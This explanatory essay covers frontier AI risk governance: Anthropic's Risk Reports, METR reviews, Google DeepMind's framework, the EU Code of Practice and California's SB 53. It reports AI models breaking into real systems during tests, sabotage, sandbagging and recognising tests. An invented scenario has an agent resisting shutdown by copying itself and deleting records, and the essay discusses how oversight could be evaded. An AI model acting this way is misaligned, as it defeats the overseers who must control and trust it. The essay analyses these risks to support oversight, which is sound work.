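The second duty is to publish *Risk Reports*, which, unlike system cards, cover the state of Anthropic's models on a given date, including some it has not released. Anthropic has to explain how abilities, threats and safeguards relate to one another, estimate the overall risk, and say why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It may redact sensitive details. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, has been able to request an outside review and has had to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

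### The argument in the August 2026 report

The first report under the new policy was Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). The second, the August *Risk Report* (2026), has a long section on misalignment that focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and a model identified only as "Model 2".

The harm Anthropic considers is sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. In an earlier assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a model that uses powerful access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. This would cause no immediate deaths, but it could contribute to a disaster years later if the altered results led Anthropic to trust a dangerous successor. The RSP therefore applies to models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate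 ability to pursue goals and hide what they are doing. For now, Anthropic expects this to matter most inside AI companies.

Anthropic's case rests on eight claims:

| Subject | Anthropic's claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Ability to act covertly | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| 2. Misalignment already found | Expected harm is low |
| 3. Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive | Very unlikely |
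| 4. Unknown misalignment that is severe but appears only in some contexts | Expected harm is low |
| 5. Safeguards against known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely to prevent catastrophic harm |
| 6. Safeguards against unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm |
| 7. The list of threats considered | Sufficient |
| 8. Misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose | Low risk |

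The first claim concerns ability. A model that cannot carry out a long plan unnoticed can do only limited harm, whatever its tendencies. This argument weakens as models improve. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, and that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly in larger models.

Claims 2 to 4 are about tendencies. Anthropic can study misalignment it has already found, such as a habit of overstating success, and ask how much damage that could do. Misalignment nobody has found is harder to deal with, so Anthropic offers four reasons to think its models have no severe and pervasive kind. Its earlier models did not seem to have it. Its experience with adversarially designed training suggests that such misalignment is somewhat unlikely. The training of these particular models was somewhat unlikely to produce it. An alignment assessment,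 in which researchers study a model's behaviour directly, makes it unlikely.

The second reason is clearer in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, which cites the difficulty of producing coherently or subtly misaligned models for research. If researchers struggle to create such models deliberately, ordinary training may be unlikely to create one by accident. But their difficulty could also mean that they used the wrong methods or failed to recognise their subtlest successes.

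A model's misalignment might appear only in certain contexts. For example, the model might behave well in thousands of conversations and badly only when it works on training its successor. Testers could miss this if they never reproduced that situation. Anthropic therefore argues that the expected harm from such misalignment is low, which is a weaker claim than that it is very unlikely to exist.

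Claims 5 and 6 concern safeguards. Anthropic uses automated systems to review records of what its models have done, isolates models during training and tests, reviews changes to its code, and blocks some actions as they happen. Reviewing records after the event works only if people can still repair the damage, so Anthropic treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. It also considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. No single piece would look suspicious, but the combined effect could slow or distort safety research.

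Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards against pervasive misalignment, calling them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The overall case therefore depends heavily on claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

The claims rest partly on the same evidence, which weakens the support they give one another. A model that was badly misaligned and good at hiding it might pass the alignment assessment and also conceal its covert abilities, so claims 1 and 3 could fail together. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the risk assessment, which could catch errors but deserves the least weight of all the evidence if the worry is that Claude deceives people.

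### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic summarises each case in a few words:

| Date | Models | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |
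| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

The system cards for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 differ mainly because of a change in what Anthropic knew about its earlier models, not because the newer model behaved worse in tests. Anthropic had based its rating of Opus 5 partly on a comparison with Fable 5, which it had already rated "very low". Opus 5 was not more capable overall, and testers had found no new worrying tendencies. If the first rating in such a chain of comparisons is wrong, the ratings based on it are unreliable too. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi quotes the Opus 5 rating, including the qualification about Mythos Preview.

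Six days after releasing Opus 5, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. When it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic said it now rated the risk "low rather than very low" because these disclosures had made it less certain. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks later with the same rating. The incidents raise the same doubts about Opus 5, although its system card still uses the older wording.

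Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

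A model that attacks a target after being told it is in a simulation may just be doing its task. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty setup, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back. The setup explains how Claude reached real systems, but whether Claude should have noticed that they were real and stopped is a separate question about its tendencies.

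The first three incidents were about 1 in 47,000 of the transcripts searched. By the 3/*n* calculation used for the biology trials, testers would need about 141,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event that rare. This estimate is rough because the true rate depends on how many of the searched runs gave Claude a real system to attack. Still, a few thousand pre-release tests without an incident would provide little evidence about behaviour this rare.

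None of these ratings comes with a probability. The UN's climate panel defines "very unlikely" as a chance of at most 10%, but a 10% chance of contributing to a global catastrophe would be alarming, so Anthropic's "very low" presumably means much less. To see how much room the words leave, suppose that a catastrophe requires a model to be misaligned, to be able to act covertly, and to get past the safeguards:

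P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(able, if misaligned) × P(safeguards fail, if both)

One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1%, "unlikely" to mean 10%, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to leave a 30% chance of failure. Multiplying these gives 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300. Another reader of the same sentences might reasonably choose 10%, 30% and 40%, which gives 1.2%, or about 1 in 83, a risk 40 times as high.

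The verbal ratings rank Anthropic's models, and the change in September showed outsiders that the company had become less confident. A made-up percentage would not have been more honest, but Anthropic could publish the range of probabilities it means by each rating, or name a rating that would change its plans. In the RSP's table, Anthropic's own plan for misalignment is to report its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. The table gives no rating at which Anthropic would hold back a model.

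### Models that recognise tests

Every behavioural test assumes that a model acts in the test roughly as it would elsewhere. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*. Joe Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92.

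Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reports that the model said without being asked that it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. In April 2026, the company reported signs of the same suspicion in about 29% of transcripts for Mythos Preview. Suspicion of testing therefore affects a substantial share of the evidence, but the two figures come from different methods, so they don't show that the rate doubled.

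A clean assessment result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and that an assessment would catch it 90% of the time when the model doesn't recognise the tests. If the model never recognised them, a clean result would reduce the chance to about 0.2%. But if a dangerous model would recognise the assessment 80% of the time and behave well whenever it did, the assessment would catch the tendency only 18% of the time (0.2 × 0.9), and a clean result would reduce the chance only to about 1.6%.

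These numbers are invented, and a model that notices a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. Researchers can partly check whether it does. In its work on Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns associated with suspecting a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some settings. Developers can also make tests more realistic, or examine records of real use, where a model has less reason to expect a test.

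In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. In the RSP, it declines to guarantee that it will keep meeting its standard on misalignment, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. The cybersecurity incidents also show how a model that wrongly believes it is being tested may treat a real company's computers as part of the exercise.

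### What outside reviewers concluded

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has been the main outside reviewer of these reports. It had access to unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). When it reviewed the report on Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

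The fourth cybersecurity incident makes that last reason look weaker. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system in January, before the review, and nobody found out until August. METR's statement was not wrong, because it was about public use. But a lack of known failures is reassuring only to the extent that someone has looked for them, and Anthropic had not yet done the search that found this one.

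METR was more critical of the February report's section on automated research, which covers the risk that AI systems speed up AI development or other sensitive science. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR (2026) published two versions of the review, one on the report as first received and one that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It recommended reading the first. Without that version, corrections made after a review could hide what the reviewer originally found.

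In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report using only Anthropic's internal version, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. The reviewers made minor edits after Anthropic commented, but changed none of their conclusions. A reviewer who sees only the developer's argument can find gaps in the reasoning, but cannot check whether the developer has left out unfavorable evidence.

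METR had much more access for its review of the August section on automated research, including extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because a company sets an early warning threshold below the point of serious danger. If the models had crossed it, though, Anthropic did not get the warning in time.

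The reviewers have therefore mostly accepted Anthropic's ratings but doubted parts of the reasoning behind them. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving them so much detail to question. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of these reports but came to welcome them because Anthropic was disclosing alarming details that it did not have to reveal.

### Google DeepMind's capability levels

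Google DeepMind gives outsiders something closer to a checklist than an argument. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in 2024, defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Version 3, from September 2025, sets such levels for three kinds of misuse: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

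To limit misuse, Google DeepMind plans security measures to stop people stealing a model's weights, and restrictions on what users can get the model to do. It runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches one, then before releasing it to the public, the company reviews a safety case and decides whether the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

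The framework treats misalignment separately and calls its approach "exploratory". It sets two levels for *instrumental reasoning*, which here means working out how to get around human control in pursuit of a goal. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. In response, the framework proposes automated monitoring of the reasoning the model writes down before it acts.

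A model reaches the second level when Google DeepMind cannot rule out that danger even with such monitoring. This could happen if the model learned to plan without writing its plans down. Google DeepMind had no safeguard ready for that level and described the problem as a subject of research. A company can set a threshold long before it knows how to respond to it, but the threshold then protects people only if the company is willing to stop when a model reaches it.

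Both levels are defined by what Google DeepMind cannot rule out, so they include precautionary classification. They also go further than OpenAI's Research Categories, which have no thresholds. But they measure ability, and a model below the first level may still have unwanted tendencies. Google DeepMind reasons that such a model could not do severe harm through deception, an argument similar to the first claim in Anthropic's case.

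*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes five tests of whether a model can get around oversight and eleven of how well it can reason about itself and its surroundings. None of the models they tested showed worrying levels of either ability. Other researchers can repeat tests like these on later models, which they cannot do with a judgement that the overall risk is "low".

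Version 3 brings misalignment closer to the main rules through another group of levels, for models that can speed up or automate AI research. Google DeepMind is concerned that people could misuse these models and that the models could act in unintended ways while helping to build their successors. For the group's advanced levels, it extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use, so a review may come before any public release.

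Google DeepMind usually publishes a model card, its equivalent of a system card, when it releases a model. With Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, it also published a separate report on the tests its framework requires, which cover both misalignment and misuse. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached any critical level. In March 2025, however, it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as an experimental model about three weeks before publishing the model card.

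Google also took part, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies let METR examine the misalignment risk from AI agents they were using internally. The assessment covered a fixed four-week period and was not tied to a release date, so it could include models that had no system card or model card because nobody outside the companies had used them yet.

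## The EU Code of Practice and its report before market release

The four companies took part in METR's assessment voluntarily. In the European Union, the AI Act, a 2024 law, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act leaves much of the detail open, so the European Commission, the EU's executive body, appointed independent experts to write *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and published it in July 2025.

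The Code's rules on catastrophic risk are in its Safety and Security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A company can sign the Code or show in another way that it complies with the Act. The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to do this, but following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

The chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model poses them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The lead drafters said in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

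### Four risks that every signatory must assess

Signatories must assess four risks, whatever the current evidence about them:

- *CBRN weapons*: a model makes an attack or accident much easier to cause, or much worse.
- *Loss of control*: people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence*: a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on a power grid.
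- *Harmful manipulation*: a model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

NIST left speculative risks off its 2024 list, but the Code requires developers to look for evidence about loss of control if they have none. Its definition of loss of control names misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes, so developers cannot limit their assessment to misuse by people.

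Signatories must also search for systemic risks beyond these four, starting from five broad types of harm: harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must consider examples such as major accidents, damage to mental health and the concentration of power. A risk counts as systemic if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale. A risk can meet these conditions before it has harmed anyone.

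This search partly fills the gap that OpenAI left when it dropped its work on "unknown unknowns". Signatories must include open-ended testing, in which testers explore what a model does without deciding beforehand which behaviour to look for. Signatories still largely decide how much effort to put into the search.

### The precautionary principle in recital (g)

The precautionary principle allows an authority to act against a serious danger before scientists have settled how large it is. EU courts have applied it for decades to food, medicine and the environment. In 2002, for example, a court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although nobody had proved that its use would make human infections harder to treat. The court held that regulators need not wait for conclusive evidence but may not act on a purely hypothetical risk.

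Recital (g) of the chapter gives the precautionary principle an important role where scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment" of a systemic risk. It adds that companies should take account of trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. Suppose the longest hacking task a developer's models can complete would take a skilled person two hours, and that this length has doubled every six months. If the trend continues, the models will be able to complete eight-hour tasks a year from now. The developer should therefore consider now what an attacker could do with such a model.

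A recital explains the purpose of a text and guides its interpretation, but it creates no separate duty. This one concerns identifying risks, so it does not determine which safeguards a company needs after identifying a risk. Trends can also stop or speed up. A forecast that models will complete eight-hour tasks is a reason to prepare a test, but it is a weak reason to withhold a model that can complete only two-hour tasks.

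Elsewhere, the chapter makes forecasting a firm commitment. Each signatory must estimate in its frontier safety framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. These forecasts are useful because the AI Office can check them later. If a company predicted 2029 but reached the higher risk level in 2027, the office would have a reason to doubt its other estimates.

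### From a scenario to a decision

Signatories run lighter tests throughout a model's life and a full assessment at least before it goes on the market. For each risk, the full assessment starts with one or more scenarios. The company then gathers general information, tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. Finally, it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

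In an invented loss-of-control case, a developer plans to sell an agent that maintains servers for several hundred businesses. In the scenario, the agent's task is to keep services running, and it treats being shut down for an update as an interruption to prevent. It copies itself to spare servers and deletes the records. The operators switch off the original but can't find all the copies, which keep altering the customers' systems.

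To learn how realistic this is, the developer reads research on self-replication, interviews experts and studies incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. It then has to test what the agent can do and what it tends to do. Its testers must try to bring out the agent's full abilities and reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms. The chapter suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most methods. Qualified outside evaluators must normally run tests too.

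Suppose the testers simulate 500 shutdowns and the agent never resists. The true rate of resistance could still be as high as 0.6%, by the 3/*n* calculation used for the biology trials. The agent succeeds in one out of ten attempts when testers tell it to copy itself. Testers also plant copying attempts in the agent's records, and the developer's monitoring misses one in 20 of them.

The developer expects 2,000 shutdowns a year. At the highest rate that fits the tests, the agent would on average resist 12 times a year, copy itself 1.2 times and do so undetected 0.06 times (2,000 × 0.006 × 0.1 × 0.05), which is roughly a 6% chance of an undetected copy each year. Without monitoring, the chance of at least one undetected copy would be about 70%.

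Signatories may express such an estimate in numbers or words, and one format the chapter offers combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". This developer calls a yearly chance below 1% "very unlikely", 1–10% "unlikely", 10–50% "possible" and anything higher "likely". It rates the impact as high and will accept an overall risk of "moderate" or lower.

The developer must also add a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. Because the agent might have recognised the simulations, the developer moves each probability up one level, unless it is already at the top:

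| Version of the agent | Probability | Probability with margin | Impact | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | Likely | Likely | High | Critical |
| Monitoring | Unlikely | Possible | High | High |
| Monitoring, and no permission to start new servers | Very unlikely | Unlikely | High | Moderate |

The developer cannot release the monitored version because its overall risk is "high", so it removes the agent's permission to start servers and tests the agent again. Copying now succeeds in one attempt out of 100. This reduces the yearly chance to about 0.6%, so the developer can accept the risk.

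Without the margin, the developer would have rated the monitored version "moderate" and released it. The margin must be "appropriate", but the chapter sets no minimum size. The developer also defined its own terms and chose which rating it would accept. A company could write "unlikely" without giving a percentage. Multiplying the estimates is also unreliable because, as in Anthropic's case, one deceptive model could make several of them wrong at once.

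### Measurable tiers for a risk that is hard to measure

A table of this kind is not enough for loss of control, because Measure 4.1 of the chapter requires signatories to define "systemic risk tiers" for each of the four listed risks. A tier describes a level of capability, much like a capability threshold, and may also reflect the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. Signatories may use other criteria instead only for risks outside the four.

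The Code of Practice thus specifies the risks first and then requires measurements, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does the reverse. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It is hard to see how testers would measure the highest tier, at which monitors can no longer reliably detect evasion.

The chapter's glossary does not define "measurable". On a strict reading, two teams testing the same model should reach nearly the same score, a standard few loss-of-control tiers would meet. On a loose reading, a written description that experts can apply would be enough, and the word would add little. Signatories may rate a risk simply as "moderate", but this does little to support the loose reading, because it applies to estimates of risk, while tiers are mainly about capability, which is easier to test.

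A company under pressure to measure something may define its tiers by whatever is easiest to count, such as the number of hours an agent can work without help. That figure is relevant, because an agent that loses track of its task after ten minutes is unlikely to escape human control. But it doesn't measure misalignment, since an agent that works alone for a week may still be obedient. Tendencies are an optional part of a tier, so the company could satisfy Measure 4.1 without setting a threshold for misalignment.

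A better tier would be based on how often monitors miss sabotage that testers have told an agent to hide. An agent might reach one tier when monitors miss 1% of its attempts and the next when they miss 20%. Google DeepMind's stealth tests show that researchers can measure parts of an agent's ability to hide sabotage. An agent might deliberately underperform in the test, so the developer would still need a safety margin.

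AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that tiers make companies decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, instead of leaving this to their discretion around the time of release. It adds that companies usually only compare test results with capability thresholds, whereas the Code's signatories must also estimate the risk itself. This is an improvement, particularly for misalignment.

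The code still lets companies choose their own risk tolerance, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes. A model that reaches a tier can go on sale if the developer can justify its safeguards. A company may also revise its tiers, though it must record how and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

Even specialists have not settled what a compliant framework looks like. METR (2025) published a free template based mainly on the chapter, but cautioned that the template might not fully comply. Requiring tiers is still sounder than leaving out loss of control until good tests exist, because the requirement gives companies a reason to develop those tests. Until then, the danger is that an AI Office official trusts a precise number too much.

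### What the Model Report contains

Signatories explain all this to the AI Office in a Model Report, which must include:

- a description of the model, how the developer trained it, how people are expected to use it and which principles it should follow
- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
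- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
- the risk estimates, with a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards
- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, and how the testers obtained and scored them
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the safeguards, their limitations and the protection against theft of the model
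- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers
- a general description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ and which new safeguards they will have.

The conditions for failure are the most valuable item for a speculative risk. The developer of the server agent might write that its case would fail if monitors missed more than one planted attempt in ten, or if customers restored the agent's permission to start servers. If either happened, the developer would have to update the report. A regulator can check conditions like these more easily than whether a risk is "moderate".

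The random samples let officials see what a model did without relying on the developer's summary, but five samples will often miss uncommon misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in 10% of test runs, the chance that at least one of five samples shows it is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If it misbehaves in 1% of runs, the chance is about 5%. The AI Office may ask for more than five samples, but it would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer behaviour. Developers must also hand over any particular run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, so they should include a known bad run even if the random sample misses it.

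The requirement for outside evaluation also has a gap, because a company can skip it in two cases. The first is when the company has searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. It then has to explain this and allow for the extra uncertainty. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. That comparison rests partly on quick benchmark tests, which may miss a change in the model's tendencies.

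### Deadlines and permitted delays

| What the company must do | When |
|---|---|
| Confirm its framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market |
| Give the AI Office the framework | Within five business days of confirming it |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market |
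| Give the AI Office an updated Model Report | Within five business days of confirming the update |
| Update the report on its most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |

If the AI Office considers that a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late. But it must provide an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any developments that change the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique. The test results and samples can follow, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before officials see the evidence behind the decision to release it.

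When the report is on time, the AI Office receives it by the day of release and can ask questions or open an investigation, but the chapter does not require signatories to wait for approval. The report comes "before market release" in the sense that the developer's work must be complete by then, but most of the scrutiny will come afterwards.

A model that a company uses only internally does not need a Model Report until the company is about to put it on the market. The six-month plans give the AI Office some notice of such models, and the company must explain in its report how the released model helps to develop or test others. The company's promise to proceed only if risks are acceptable also covers development and use. But it can still use an internal model extensively before its next report is due.

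Incident reports have shorter deadlines. A signatory must send an initial report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. It has 10 days for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These duties apply throughout a model's life, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face could require a report even if the model had never been on sale.

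### What the public sees

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. EU confidentiality rules apply to the report once the office has it. Signatories must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary has to describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, but signatories may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

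AI Frontiers describes publication as mandatory, which overlooks this condition. A company could argue that the public does not need a summary because the AI Office already has the full report. That argument would be weak for a frontier model, since outside researchers often find problems that developers miss, but the company is the first to judge whether a summary is needed. A company need not publish anything for a similarly safe or safer model.

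A company may need to keep test details and development plans confidential, but it could usually publish its reasons for proceeding and the conditions for failure with few cuts. Outsiders could then notice when one of those conditions came true.

### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 full signatories, and it gave no explanation for the smaller number. The list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others, such as ServiceNow and IBM, are better known for business software than for training the most advanced models, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how much of the frontier the Safety and Security chapter covers.

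xAI signed only that chapter. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but considered the Code's copyright rules an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. It must therefore show by other means that it obeys the Act on copyright and transparency.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The Code does go into more detail than the Act, which requires providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but has no rule about five random samples or a six-month update. The drafters could reply that the Act's briefly worded duties also create uncertainty, and that companies had asked how to meet them.

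Meta must still comply with the law even though it refused to sign. The European Commission explains in its *General FAQ* that a company that opts out of a chapter loses the easier way to show compliance on that subject. When overseeing signatories, the Commission plans to focus on whether they follow the Code. A company that has not signed must persuade officials that its own method is adequate, and they may well judge that method against the Code.

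### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

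When enforcement began, the Commission listed the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the list contains the Code's four risks, including loss of control, and adds threats to fundamental rights. Companies that have not signed the Code should therefore still expect to have to address its four risks.

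The AI Office sent its first requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent outside testing and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the companies, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

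The AI Office sent another set of requests, about copyright and transparency, to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance. Both sets are an early stage of enforcement, and receiving a request is not evidence of a violation. A company can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model.

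The Commission's language became sharper after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. By early December, no fine or recall of a general-purpose model appears to have followed.

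A recall works best when a company runs the model on its own servers and can cut off access. A recall would do little about an agent that escaped during an internal test, since that model might not be on the EU market at all. Incident reports and safeguards during development matter more in such cases.

At a meeting in July 2026, the AI Office and the signatories discussed how data on real-world use could complement tests done before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such data could be especially useful for models that recognise when they are being tested.

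Officials also need the expertise to challenge what companies send them. When the Code came out, its lead drafters called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and for higher pay to attract technical specialists. They worried that nobody at the office was assigned to follow the frontier of AI development. Without such specialists, officials could check whether a Model Report has every required part, but they would struggle to tell whether a developer's safety margin was large enough.

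## Public risk reports under California, New York and Illinois law

Under the EU Code, a regulator sees far more than the public does. The frontier model laws passed by California, New York and Illinois rely more on publication. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first of these, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

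After vetoing a more demanding bill in 2024, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, which shaped SB 53. Lawmakers softened the bill before passing it. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of internal use confidential. An earlier version, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, also required annual outside audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers dropped that requirement.

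### What California counts as a catastrophic risk

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of the law. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

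- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Under this definition, a catastrophic risk must meet the criteria for both the size of the harm and its cause. A model that evades control but could do only $10 million of damage does not pose a catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the criteria as if meeting any one were enough.

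SB 53's wording on cyberattacks covers only those that a model carries out without human oversight. The definition therefore seems to exclude an attack on a hospital network that kills 60 patients if a criminal directs the model through every step. The EU Code's category of cyber offence has no such limit, and the Code also covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53 omits.

SB 53 excludes risks posed by information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook that contains the same facts, but not to a competitor's chatbot. Falls in share prices also do not count as damage. If an attack destroyed $200 million of a bank's systems and reduced its market value by $3 billion, only the $200 million would count.

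### Whether a speculative risk is "foreseeable"

SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material", and no court seems to have interpreted either word in this law.

On a broad reading, a risk is foreseeable if a careful developer could describe in advance how the harm would happen, even if nobody knows the odds. Loss of control would qualify. Lawmakers listed evasion of control as a cause although it had never led to a disaster on this scale, so if past cases were required, that part of the definition would cover almost nothing. The law also requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds for capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk, and it instructs courts to construe it liberally.

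On a narrow reading, a danger inferred from argument alone is not foreseeable, and a very unlikely danger is not material. A developer could argue that its tests had found nothing alarming and that a panel's guess about extinction is not evidence. This reading has some support in the findings, where the legislature calls for care in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks".

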